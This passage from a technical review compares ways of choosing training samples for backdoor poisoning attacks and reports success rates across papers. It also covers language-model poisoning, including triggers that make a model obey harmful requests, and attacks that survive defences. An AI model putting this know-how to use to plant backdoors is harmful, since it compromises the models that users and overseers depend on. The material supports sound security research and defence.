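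Selecting images by loss, which needs the whole training set, worked about as well as selecting them by VICReg features. It was worse for BadNets (87.6% against 91.7%), better for Blended (58.2% against 52.9%) and level for SIG. The paper's comparison gives 66.5% for VICReg on Blended, but that result is with 20% of the class poisoned, while the other figures are for 10%.

The results were weakest on the traffic signs in GTSRB, where BadNets barely worked with 10% of the class poisoned. With 20% poisoned, its best success rate was 21.3%, using features from a network trained with labels. When Nguyen and colleagues tried different target classes with the SIG trigger, targeted selection raised success from 1.7% to 24.4% for a class of 300 images, but only from 43.9% to 44.7% for a class of 900. BadNets also failed on a set of sketches, where success rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. On photographs of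 faces, with 20% of the target person's images poisoned, success with SIG rose from 13.2% to 24.9%.

The alternative method sometimes did worse than random selection. It mixes the target class with unrelated photographs, trains a classifier on the mixture, and ranks the target-class images by loss. On GTSRB with VGG-19, the version that kept the photographs' original classes gave the Blended attack a success rate of 20.2%, compared with 26.4% for random selection. Traffic signs are easy to tell apart from unrelated photographs, such as those of churches, so this classifier may learn little about which signs resemble other signs.

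The choice of k made little difference. SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 82.4% with k = 5 and 78.9% with k = 500. An early version of the paper, *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*, reported 91% for SIG at a 10% poisoning ratio, higher than any SIG result at that ratio in the final paper, so other details must matter more than k.

Some experiments also deliberately poison the most typical images, and their results show that the score identifies bad choices as well as good ones. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a strong clean-label attack in which the attacker optimises the trigger in advance and needs only examples of the target class. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to 25 CIFAR-10 images, average success over three runs was 13.1% with the most typical images, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with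 the most atypical. On Tiny ImageNet, the same three choices gave 2.9%, 13.8% and 38.5% for the SIG attack.

### Matching the images to the trigger

Zhixiao Wu and colleagues added a second consideration to the forgetting count: which classes the surrogate mistakes an image for. Let n_m(x) be the number of times it mistakes image x for class m, and N_m the total of such mistakes over the whole target class. The image's score is

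score(x) = Σ_m w_m · n_m(x), with w_m = 1 − g(N_m) / Σⱼ g(Nⱼ)

where g is an increasing function such as log(1 + N), N or N². Common mistakes get less weight. If the surrogate often takes trucks for automobiles and rarely for frogs, a truck that it takes for a frog gains more.

The best g depended on the size of the trigger. When the trigger was a blended picture covering the whole 32-by-32-pixel image, the best g raised attack success from 70.5% with plain forgetting counts to 84.9%. When the picture was 20 pixels wide, the best g raised success only from 66.8% to 70.7%. The researchers conclude that the variety of mistakes matters more for large triggers.

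They also selected images where the trigger would be hard to see, such as pictures with a dark area where a black patch will go, and redesigned the triggers to put more of the change into colours that people notice less. The table shows the attack success (%) for combinations of these choices when 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned.

| Changes to the attack | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 53.4 |
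| Hard images | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Images that hide the trigger | 21.3 | 57.9 |
| Redesigned trigger | 38.7 | 60.5 |
| Hard images and redesigned trigger | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| All three | 77.7 | 77.5 |

For BadNets, selecting hard images helped much more than redesigning the trigger, and combining the two worked best. Hiding the trigger as well lowered attack success by 7 to 9 points because the attacker had to pass over some of the hardest images. The random BadNets baseline has a 20.5% success rate here but 37.2% in the same paper's earlier comparison, both at 1% poisoning. Different patches may explain the gap, since Zhixiao Wu and colleagues found that black-and-white patches work much better than single-colour ones.

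They also combined their selection score with *Narcissus* and reached 96.1% success by poisoning two images, or 0.004% of the training set. Nguyen and colleagues had a lower success rate with 25 atypical images, so the two experiments must differ in more than how they select images.

### A check from text classification

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy separated hard examples from undecided ones. Their tasks have two classes, so a classifier is most uncertain when it gives the target class a probability of 0.5. One strategy poisons the target-class texts with the lowest probability, which the surrogate model is most likely to have misclassified. A second poisons the texts just above 0.5, and a third poisons those just below it. Each strategy poisons 2% of the training set.

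Over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the attack's average success was 67.7% for images with the lowest probabilities, 55.2% for those just above 0.5, 53.1% for those just below it, and 42.2% for randomly selected images. This suggests that images the model gets wrong are more useful to the attacker than images it is undecided about.

The averages overstate that difference because some training runs failed. With RoBERTa, one of the four language models, several runs ended with zero attack success and a clean accuracy that suggests the model gave every text the same label. Without RoBERTa, the four averages are 69.8%, 62.8%, 60.0% and 49.8%. The order is the same, but the lead of the lowest-probability texts over those just above 0.5 shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7. On one dataset of hateful comments, random selection beat the lowest-probability strategy for three of the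 four triggers when the attacked model was an LSTM, an older type of network.

### One scale for both kinds of attack

These results are consistent with the idea that an image's usefulness to the attack depends mainly on how hard it is to fit, without the trigger, to the label it will have in training. In both kinds of attack, this difficulty is −ln p_t, where p_t is a clean model's probability for the target class. In a clean-label attack, it equals the image's ordinary loss. The table gives this value for the trucks above and for automobiles A and B from the earlier example, with "truck" as the target class.

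| Image | Label during training | p_t | Difficulty, −ln p_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical automobile (A) | Truck (changed) | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Automobile near the boundary (B) | Truck (changed) | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Typical truck | Truck (unchanged) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Undecided truck | Truck (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Misclassified truck | Truck (unchanged) | 0.05 | 3.0 |

Most images outside the target class are like A, so a random dirty-label attack already uses hard examples, and choosing images nearer the boundary gives it easier ones. A random clean-label attack uses very easy examples, because most images inside the target class are like the typical truck. Choosing images nearer the boundary therefore gives it harder ones. The undecided truck and automobile B are nearly equally difficult, but the truck is a good choice for a clean-label attack, while B is a poor choice for a dirty-label attack.

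Nguyen and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. They say dirty-label attacks are strong because the poisoned images look unlike the target class, which forces the model to rely on the trigger, and they look for hard clean-label images to imitate this. Turner and colleagues had already argued that poisoned images need to be hard to classify without the trigger. The claim that a single scale also explains why He and colleagues lost attack strength with boundary sampling, and why representation distance helps, is an inference. Wu, Han and colleagues left clean-label attacks out of their study, and Nguyen and colleagues left out dirty-label ones, so neither group tested both. A direct test would poison equal numbers of clean-label and dirty-label images at the same values of −ln p_t. If the account is right, success should depend on that value and hardly at all on whether the attacker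 changed the label.

If this account is right, typical clean-label images should work less well than random ones, and the *Narcissus* and SIG experiments strongly confirm this. Images that a classifier misclassifies with high confidence should also work better than uncertain ones, which the text results moderately support.

Clean-label images that are hard to fit aren't necessarily easier to catch. A hard-to-fit picture of a truck is still correctly labelled "truck", so a person checking labels has no mistake to find. Nguyen and colleagues found that atypical images raised BadNets success against Anti-Backdoor Learning from 16.6% to 68.0%. But when Zhixiao Wu and colleagues poisoned 3% of CIFAR-10 with the blended trigger, the same defence cut attack success to 9.2% with often-forgotten images and only to 15.1% with random ones.

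Several results don't fit this explanation. Loss is the most direct measure of how hard an image is to classify, yet selecting by forgetting counts beat selecting by loss by 12 to 46 points on CIFAR-10. The loss could have been measured at the wrong point in the surrogate's training, but the images with the highest loss may also be mislabelled or bizarre ones that the network memorises one by one. Choosing images with a variety of mistakes helped further, which suggests that the poisoned images also need to differ from one another, as Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found in dirty-label attacks. In the text experiments, examples whose correct label had a probability just below 0.5 did slightly worse than those just above it, even though they are slightly harder. There may have been too few of them to supply all the poisoned examples the attacker needed, since a trained surrogate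 misclassifies few of its own training examples.

Choosing hard images also can't help much if the network hardly learns the trigger, which may be what happened with BadNets on traffic signs. And attack success can rise a lot without selecting for difficulty. When Zhixiao Wu and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10, choosing images that hide the BadNets patch raised success from 34.1% to 70.4%, almost as much as choosing hard images did (73.2%). They suggest that when an image already resembles the trigger, its own features compete less with the trigger during training.

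## How large is the gain over random selection in like-for-like tests?

Gains reported in different papers are hard to compare because their random baselines differ so much. With the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that random selection succeeded 99.9% of the time with 100 poisoned images, while Zhu and colleagues found only 62.6% success with 108 images, which left far more room for improvement.

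The best comparison so far is by Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested seven ways of choosing images, including random selection and their own new method, under the same conditions.

### The test

Yang and colleagues ran dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, using the BadNets patch and the blended picture as triggers. Imagenette has about 9,500 training photographs from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. For each of the six combinations of dataset and trigger, all selection methods were given the same pool of images outside the target class, the same number of images to poison and the same victim model, a ResNet-18. Each result is the average of five runs. Methods that need a surrogate model used PreActResNet-18, which is closely related to ResNet-18.

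The comparison includes FUS, which keeps the samples that a network often forgets; representation distance, which keeps the samples that a network places far from the target class; and three more recent methods.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, proposed PFS, which avoids the trial attacks that FUS needs. A pretrained network E turns each clean image x and its triggered copy x′ into lists of features, and the attacker measures how similar the two lists are:

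s(x) = cos(E(x), E(x′))

A high score means the trigger hardly changes the features. The poisoned copy is almost the same as the original but has a different label, which should make it hard to learn. On CIFAR-10, the 500 images with the highest scores gave a stronger attack than the 500 with the lowest, but a weaker one than 500 random images. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of variety. PFS therefore takes ten times as many high-scoring images as the attacker needs and draws the final set from them at random. FUS++, by an overlapping group of researchers, handles the same problem in the same way.

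Xun, Jia and colleagues introduced high-frequency screening in 2024. The method ranks images by the energy in their abrupt changes in brightness, such as those in fur or gravel, and does not require training a model.

Influence-based selection comes from Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*. It estimates how much each poisoned sample would help the attack, without retraining the network for each one. If a sample x′ gets slightly more weight in training, the loss on triggered validation images changes in proportion to

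−gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x′)

where g is the gradient of that validation loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and ∇ℓ(x′) is the sample's own gradient. The attacker wants samples that lower the loss the most.

To save time, Wei and colleagues score only the images closest to the average features of their class, which on CIFAR-10 means one image in 30. They also take the same number from each class, because they found that FUS chose very unequal numbers when the trigger was faint. Each restriction strengthened the attack. With a blended trigger on 1% of ImageNet-10's training set, the attack's success rate was 64.5% with neither restriction, 67.3% with equal class numbers, 68.9% with only central images scored, and 70.9% with both.

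### Covering the pool instead of ranking it

A method that scores images one at a time can easily choose near-duplicates, because similar images tend to get similar scores. If a red lorry photographed from the side scores highest, other red lorries photographed from the side probably score nearly as high. Once the network has trained on one of them with the trigger, the next produces almost the same gradient and adds little. This repetition is a bigger problem for an attacker with 20 images than for one with 500.

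Yang and colleagues therefore choose the images as a set. If the attacker can poison B images, their method works like this:

1. Run every image outside the target class through a pretrained network, DINOv3 in the main experiments, and scale each list of features to length 1.
2. Divide the images into B groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places B centres so as to make the average squared distance from each image to its nearest centre small.
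3. Poison the image nearest the centre of each group.

The aim is a low coverage error, which is the average squared distance from each candidate to the nearest chosen image:

Δ₂(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖hᵢ − h_s‖², with the minimum over all s in S

Here S is the chosen set, n is the number of candidates, and hᵢ is the feature list of image i. Suppose each image has a single feature, the six candidates have the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and the attacker can poison two. If the score rises with the feature, choosing the highest scores would select 11 and 12, with a coverage error of 41. The coverage method would select 2 and 11, with an error of 0.67.

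Yang and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound. Let A(i) be the effect of poisoning image i on how strongly the network assigns a triggered test image to the target class, measured over one small training step. The average of A over the chosen images differs from its average over the whole pool by at most

L √Δ₂(S) + M Γ(S)

L limits how quickly A can change between images with similar features, and M is an upper limit on the effect of any chosen image. Γ measures how unequal the groups are, which matters because an image that represents 10% of the pool has no more weight in training than one that represents 2%.

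The bound shows that a well-spread set has about the same effect as an average over the whole pool. A random sample also has that effect on average, but with more variation, so the bound gives a reason to expect steadier results than random selection, but not necessarily better ones. Less variation would still raise average success if bad draws reduce success more than good draws increase it, which is plausible when success is already close to 100%.

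### The results

On CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger and 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the training set), the attack success rate was 81.2% with random selection, 86.1% with FUS, 91.1% with representation distance and 98.3% with coverage. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) and standard deviation for all six combinations, with the poison count in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, BadNets (20) | CIFAR-10, Blended (20) | Tiny ImageNet, BadNets (150) | Tiny ImageNet, Blended (100) | Imagenette, BadNets (23) | Imagenette, Blended (94) |
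|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 87.3 ± 4.4 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 93.3 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 14.7 | 86.3 ± 3.9 |
| FUS | 86.1 ± 3.9 | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 86.0 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 78.7 ± 5.7 | 92.6 ± 3.2 |
| Representation distance | 91.1 ± 4.1 | 92.8 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 0.3 | 94.4 ± 0.6 | 87.4 ± 3.2 | 91.7 ± 3.4 |
| PFS | 85.7 ± 4.4 | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 1.7 | 93.9 ± 2.0 | 83.4 ± 5.0 | 89.5 ± 2.8 |
| High-frequency screening | 84.3 ± 3.9 | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 86.8 ± 2.5 | 93.9 ± 2.7 | 84.5 ± 3.8 | 89.1 ± 2.7 |
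| Influence-based | 86.2 ± 5.5 | 89.4 ± 1.4 | 91.1 ± 1.5 | 94.2 ± 1.7 | 85.4 ± 4.4 | 88.7 ± 4.0 |
| Coverage | 98.3 ± 0.7 | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 98.2 ± 1.1 | 96.1 ± 1.7 | 95.0 ± 2.0 |

Coverage had the largest lead over random selection in every test, between 5 and 28 points. The other five methods nearly always beat random selection, but by much less, and chance could explain some of their smaller leads. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, high-frequency screening's 3.1-point lead has a standard error of about 2 points. With the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, four of the five were less than a point ahead.

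Coverage's largest lead over random selection, on Imagenette with BadNets, is also the least certain. Random selection varied so much that at least one of its five runs must have been below 62%, and a 95% confidence interval for coverage's lead runs from about 10 to 46 points. Leaving out this combination lowers coverage's average lead from 12.9 points to 10.0.

The gap also depends on the target class. The main results for CIFAR-10 use "airplane". When Yang and colleagues tried all ten classes with BadNets and 20 images, coverage reached roughly 95% to 99% for nine of them and 89% for "frog". Random selection reached about 45% for "frog", a gap of about 44 points instead of 17.

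### What produces the gain?

Yang and colleagues also tested variations on their method, again with BadNets and 20 images on CIFAR-10.

| How the 20 images were chosen | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random draw | 81.2 |
| Random draw with the same class counts as coverage | 87.4 |
| One random image from each k-means group | 90.9 |
| Coverage applied separately within each class | 96.9 |
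| Coverage | 98.3 |
| Worst-case coverage (k-center) | about 51 |

The random draw with matched class counts scored 11 points below coverage but 6 points above an ordinary random draw, so the class mix may account for about a third of the total gain. Xia and colleagues found that matching class counts to a FUS selection made no difference, but their attacks succeeded about 95% of the time, which took well over 1,000 poisoned images in their setup. With that many images, every class is well represented under either mix, whereas a random draw of 20 often misses a class.

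Drawing one random image from each group gave 90.9%, and taking the central image instead added another 7.4 points. This suggests that something besides coverage also helps. An image near the centre of its group is probably typical, and typical images from other classes seem to work well in dirty-label attacks. Wei and colleagues' improvement from considering only images near their class average fits this explanation. So does the coverage method's error, which was only 13.9% lower than that of random draws with matched class counts, a small difference to account for 11 points of attack success.

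Selecting for worst-case coverage did far worse than random selection. The k-center rule chooses images to minimise the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image, so some of the 20 images must be outliers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images should represent the bulk of the pool, not merely differ from each other. But outliers are also untypical, so the result doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of typicality. A clearer test would compare two sets of equally typical images, one spread across the pool and the other bunched together.

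The choice of clustering algorithm matters less. All the algorithms Yang and colleagues tried, except k-center, gave between 95.0% and 98.3%. Replacing DINOv3 with any of four other pretrained networks gave at least 95.5%.

### Success and selection time

The table compares each method's average success over the six combinations with the time it took to choose the images on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Average attack success (%) | Lead over random (points) | Selection time (seconds) |
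|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.4 | n/a | under 1 |
| High-frequency screening | 87.8 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Coverage | 96.3 | 12.9 | 21 |
| PFS | 88.2 | 4.9 | 43 |
| Representation distance | 91.1 | 7.8 | 354 |
| Influence-based | 89.1 | 5.8 | 2,828 |
| FUS | 87.6 | 4.2 | 3,542 |

FUS took the longest and had the smallest lead. Coverage took 21 seconds, not counting the training of DINOv3, which the attacker downloads already trained. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much time this can save on CIFAR-10, where PFS took 17 seconds with a network that was already trained and 562 seconds with the training included.

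### Methods tend to win their authors' tests

Yang and colleagues' results should be read with caution, because they designed the winning method and ran the test themselves, and earlier comparisons ranked some of the same methods differently. In their tests, representation distance beat PFS in five of the six combinations, and also beat influence-based selection in five of the six. But Li, Sun and colleagues found that PFS beat both representation distance and FUS on Tiny ImageNet with all four triggers. In Wei and colleagues' own comparison, influence-based selection beat representation distance in nearly every setting.

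Authors usually know best how to tune their own method, and small changes to the setup can hurt a competing method. Li, Sun and colleagues partly justify PFS by arguing that each poisoned sample lies very close to its clean original, which has a different label. This argument requires the original to stay in the training set, but Yang and colleagues replace it with the poisoned copy. Wei and colleagues found no public code for high-frequency screening, so they wrote their own version.

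Later results supported selection by representation distance more strongly. Wu, Han and colleagues had reported that it beat random selection by 5 to 8 points with 35 to 55 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues, using the same kind of trigger, found a lead of 10 points with 20 images.

The comparison omits two relevant methods, boundary sampling and the learned selection of Zhu and colleagues. Boundary sampling would probably have done badly in the main comparison, which uses no defence, because it was weaker than random selection under that condition. But because it was left out, the study doesn't show how selecting uncertain images compares with random selection when the victim uses a defence.

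Yang and colleagues also chose very small poison counts because each image matters more when there are few of them. Their test of different counts covers only 17 to 20 images, so evidence about larger attacks has to come from other papers.

### How the gap closes as the poison count grows

Li, Sun and colleagues tested PFS on CIFAR-10 with three different numbers of poisoned images. The table shows their attack success rates (%), averaged over three networks and six ways of transforming the training images. The first column gives the number of poisoned images as a percentage of the number of clean ones.

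| Poison count | BadNets: random | BadNets: PFS | Lead | Blended: random | Blended: PFS | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 93.6 | 98.0 | 4.4 | 81.9 | 89.3 | 7.4 |
| 750 (1.5%) | 95.2 | 98.2 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 96.1 | 98.4 | 2.3 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Doubling the poison count roughly halved the lead over random selection with both triggers. The blended figures at 1% are slightly uncertain because the paper lists identical results for all three networks under one transformation, which looks like a copying error.

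The lead of FUS over random selection also shrinks as more images are poisoned. In the experiments that Xia and colleagues used to choose its settings, FUS beat an effectively random selection by 4.5 points with 500 poisoned images and by 2.1 points with 1,750.

The gap closes mainly because both methods approach 100% success, but selection still prevents a large share of the remaining failures. With the blended trigger, PFS eliminated 41% of random selection's failures at 500 images and 50% at 1,000. With BadNets, the share fell only from 69% to 59%. An attacker who needs the trigger to work almost every time might still care about this reduction, even though the lead is small in percentage points.

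The gap also closes when there are too few poisoned images for any selection method to work, as with 27 images in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. They also tried a harder attack, in which the trigger moves each class to the next one instead of moving every class to a single target. With the BadNets patch, random and learned selection both had success rates below 1% with 54 poisoned images. With 108 images, random selection reached 0.9% and learned selection reached 36.6%. With 216, they reached 39.9% and 67.0%, respectively.

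The gain over random selection depends more on how close random selection already is to 100% than on the number of poisoned images, so no particular poisoning rate marks the point where selection stops mattering. With the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues got 93.3% from 100 random images, and PFS added 0.7 points. Li, Sun and colleagues poisoned ten times as many images on the same dataset, but random selection gave them 86.4%, and PFS added 8.4 points.

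At a fixed poisoning rate, a fainter trigger can bring back the gap between selection methods. Wei and colleagues poisoned 1% of the ImageNet-10 training set with a patch trigger. When they halved the trigger's strength, attack success fell by more than 40 points for both FUS and representation distance. Influence-based selection was then more than 5 points ahead of the other methods.

A defence can have the same effect. With 1% of Tiny ImageNet poisoned and the BadNets trigger, attack success was only 4 to 5 points higher for PFS than for random selection without a defence. Li, Sun and colleagues then applied SCALE-UP, which amplifies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's prediction stays unusually constant. Attack success fell to 32.7% for random selection and 45.2% for PFS, a gap of 12.5 points.

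## Is a percentage a sound measure of the attacker's budget?

In the like-for-like tests, every selection method poisoned the same number of images from the same dataset, so it made no difference whether the budget was a count or a percentage. The choice matters when datasets differ in size. If success depends on the percentage, an attack on a dataset of a million images needs 20 times as many poisoned images as an attack on a dataset of 50,000, whereas both need the same number if success depends on the count.

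### What a percentage measures well

Within one dataset, a percentage is easy to state and to convert into a count. It also determines some of the defender's work. If a defender checks m randomly chosen images and a share p of the dataset is poisoned, the chance of finding at least one poisoned sample is about

1 − (1 − p)^m

If 1% of the whole training set is poisoned, a random sample of about 300 images has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, whether the dataset has 50,000 images or 5 million. At 0.01%, the sample needs about 30,000 images for the same chance.

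The percentage also affects how well some automatic detectors work. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tests detectors that flag samples far from their nearest neighbours. At a high poisoning rate, a poisoned sample's neighbours are often poisoned too, so it no longer looks isolated unless the detector compares it with more neighbours. With 10% of the data poisoned, one detector ranked every poisoned sample as less suspicious than every clean one.

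A defender who has to check a fixed percentage of the data by hand has more work to do on a larger dataset. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that 1% of its largest image collection is over 78,000 images. The percentage poisoned also doesn't predict how much clean data a repair will need. In the same study, 2,000 poisoned samples, about 0.16% of ImageNet-1K, created a backdoor, and removing it completely took about 40% of the clean dataset.

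The percentage is also a natural measure for an attacker who just wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study this kind of attack on language models. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

(1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the two kinds of data. They prove that, if these losses are smooth and the clean solution is a well-defined minimum, the parameters move by an amount proportional to ε and the damage on clean data generally grows as ε². In their experiments, the damage followed a power of ε that wasn't a whole number, but it still depended on the share.

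A backdoor attacker doesn't need to make the model worse on clean data. Clean images don't carry the trigger, so a flexible enough network can fit both them and the poisoned samples, whether the poisoned fraction ε is 1% or 0.01%. On this argument, the attack succeeds if the training set has enough poisoned samples for the network to learn a general rule about the trigger, and training lasts long enough. The number of poisoned samples would then be a better measure of the attacker's budget than the percentage, but experiments only partly support this.

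### The same percentage at different dataset sizes

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, while the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images. Two were backdoor attacks:

- The clean-label backdoor is the attack by Turner and colleagues that distorts images before adding the trigger.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor distorts images so that a network represents them like triggered ones, without showing the trigger in the training data.

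The other two attacks have no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one particular test image. Feature collision gives each poisoned image nearly the same features as that test image. Convex polytope instead makes the test image's features a weighted average of the poisoned images' features.

The table gives the share of trials (%) in which each attack succeeded.

| Training images | Poison count | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
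|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 46 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 63 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 55 | 72 | 82 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 59 | 72 | 55 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68 | 62 | 80 | 43 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92 | 53 | 78 | 26 |

When both attacks poison 1% of the training images, convex polytope looks far stronger than the clean-label backdoor with 500 images but weaker with 50,000. Someone comparing a paper that used a small dataset with one that used a large dataset could therefore rank the attacks wrongly, even if the percentages were identical. The standard errors imply only about 50 trials per result for every attack except the hidden-trigger backdoor, but the reversal is much too large to be chance.

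The experiment doesn't show why success changed, because the poison count and the training-set size both grew a hundredfold, and the amount of training grew too. For the clean-label backdoor, the victim trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128 images, which is about 400 training steps with 500 images and 39,100 with 50,000. The attack's success stayed near zero up to 200 poisoned images and then rose steeply. The attack may need a few hundred poisoned images, or the network may need more training or more clean data before it learns the trigger.

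The convex polytope results are harder to reconcile with the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images. The attacker had 100 times as many poisoned images at the end as at the start, but the attack worked about a quarter as often.

Each attack also ran in a version of its original setup, with its own network and training method. A repeat of the test used one common setup, in which the victim trains only the last layer of a network already trained on CIFAR-100. The clean-label backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5% there at any dataset size. Convex polytope's success rate still fell, from 33% with 25 poisoned images out of 2,500 to 4% with 500 out of 50,000.

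The researchers also tried larger budgets in the same setup with the training set held at 2,500 images, which allows a comparison at a fixed number of poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials when the training set had 2,500 images but only 14% when it had 25,000. Convex polytope fell from 49% to 2%. Clean data therefore greatly dilutes the poison in these two attacks, probably because a larger training set contains more clean images that resemble the chosen test image and help the network classify it correctly. Clean images don't counteract a trigger in this way, so backdoors may behave differently, but both backdoor attacks were too weak in this setup to show whether they do.

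### The same count with more clean data

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied the size of the dataset. The paper attacked CLIP, which learns from photographs with captions instead of labels. CLIP trains an image network and a text network to produce similar features for a photograph and its caption. The attacker adds a patch to some photographs and gives them captions that describe the target class.

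With 300 poisoned photographs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million examples, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that once a model has trained on a threshold number of poisoned examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But the threshold seems to rise with the size of the dataset, since 75 poisoned examples were enough in a dataset of one million but not in one of two million.

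Each result comes from eight models. To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis measured how much more similar the features of two triggered images are than those of two ordinary images, instead of measuring the attack success rate. In a separate test of the success rate, 300 poisoned examples out of 3 million fooled CLIP about half the time. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports 95% success on the same collection with 75 poisoned examples, and 99% with 1,500. The two studies must differ in the trigger, the target or the training, and these differences had a larger effect than the fourfold difference in both the count and the percentage.

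The largest experiment with a fixed number of poisoned samples is on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the model produce gibberish. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

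Model size and dataset size grew together, so larger models might have learned more from each poisoned document, offsetting the dilution. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the result held. It also held when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, where raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

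These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor learned from the original training text would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The results are strong evidence that a backdoor doesn't always need a fixed percentage of the data, but weaker evidence about image classifiers, which are usually much smaller and are trained on many passes over the same labelled pictures.

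### Does a constant count hold for image classifiers?

The most direct test is in the appendix of *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which attacks face recognition. The trigger is a real object that a person wears, and the attacker slightly distorts photographs of the target person. The researchers poisoned 10% of the target person's photographs, or about 25 images, and then added photographs of other people to the dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for five pairs of people.

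| Pair | 100 people (6,227 images) | 200 people (9,227 images) | 400 people (15,227 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| 5–1 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| 6–8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 51.5 |
| 7–3 | 93.2 | 67.9 | 86.7 |
| 9–5 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 59.1 |

The paper's conclusion that a larger dataset has only a minimal effect seems too strong. The average falls from 91.5% to 75.7%, and two of the five pairs lose more than 30 percentage points, when the dataset grows only about 2.4 times. But a strict percentage rule would not easily explain the two pairs that barely change. Every added image belongs to a new class, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more people to tell apart.

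Extra clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The rest of the training set was 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%, even though the poisoned share of the training set fell from 20% to 4.3%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the result.

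Without clean images of 0 to 4, the network can fit the poisoned labels by associating "7" with either the patch or the shapes of those digits. Once those clean images are added, it can't fit all the labels using the shapes alone. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the result to 6.2%, so the effect depends on which clean images are added.

Clarke and colleagues also propose a simple regression model, mainly to explain similar results in language models. The strength of the backdoor is

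L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists relying on the task and on the trigger. As similar clean data accumulates, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the poison count and not on the percentage.

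This model leaves out dilution. In the language experiments, adding clean data eventually weakened the backdoor, once the average training batch had fewer than one poisoned example. This limit isn't universal, since Carlini and Terzis's attack still worked with up to a million training examples. They used 75 poisoned examples and batches of 1,024, so the average fell below one per batch once the training set passed about 77,000.

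In an ordinary dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, the training set already contains thousands of clean images from the poisoned classes, so adding more may not help the attack in the same way. The digit experiment shows that clean data doesn't always weaken an attack, but it doesn't give a count that would work elsewhere.

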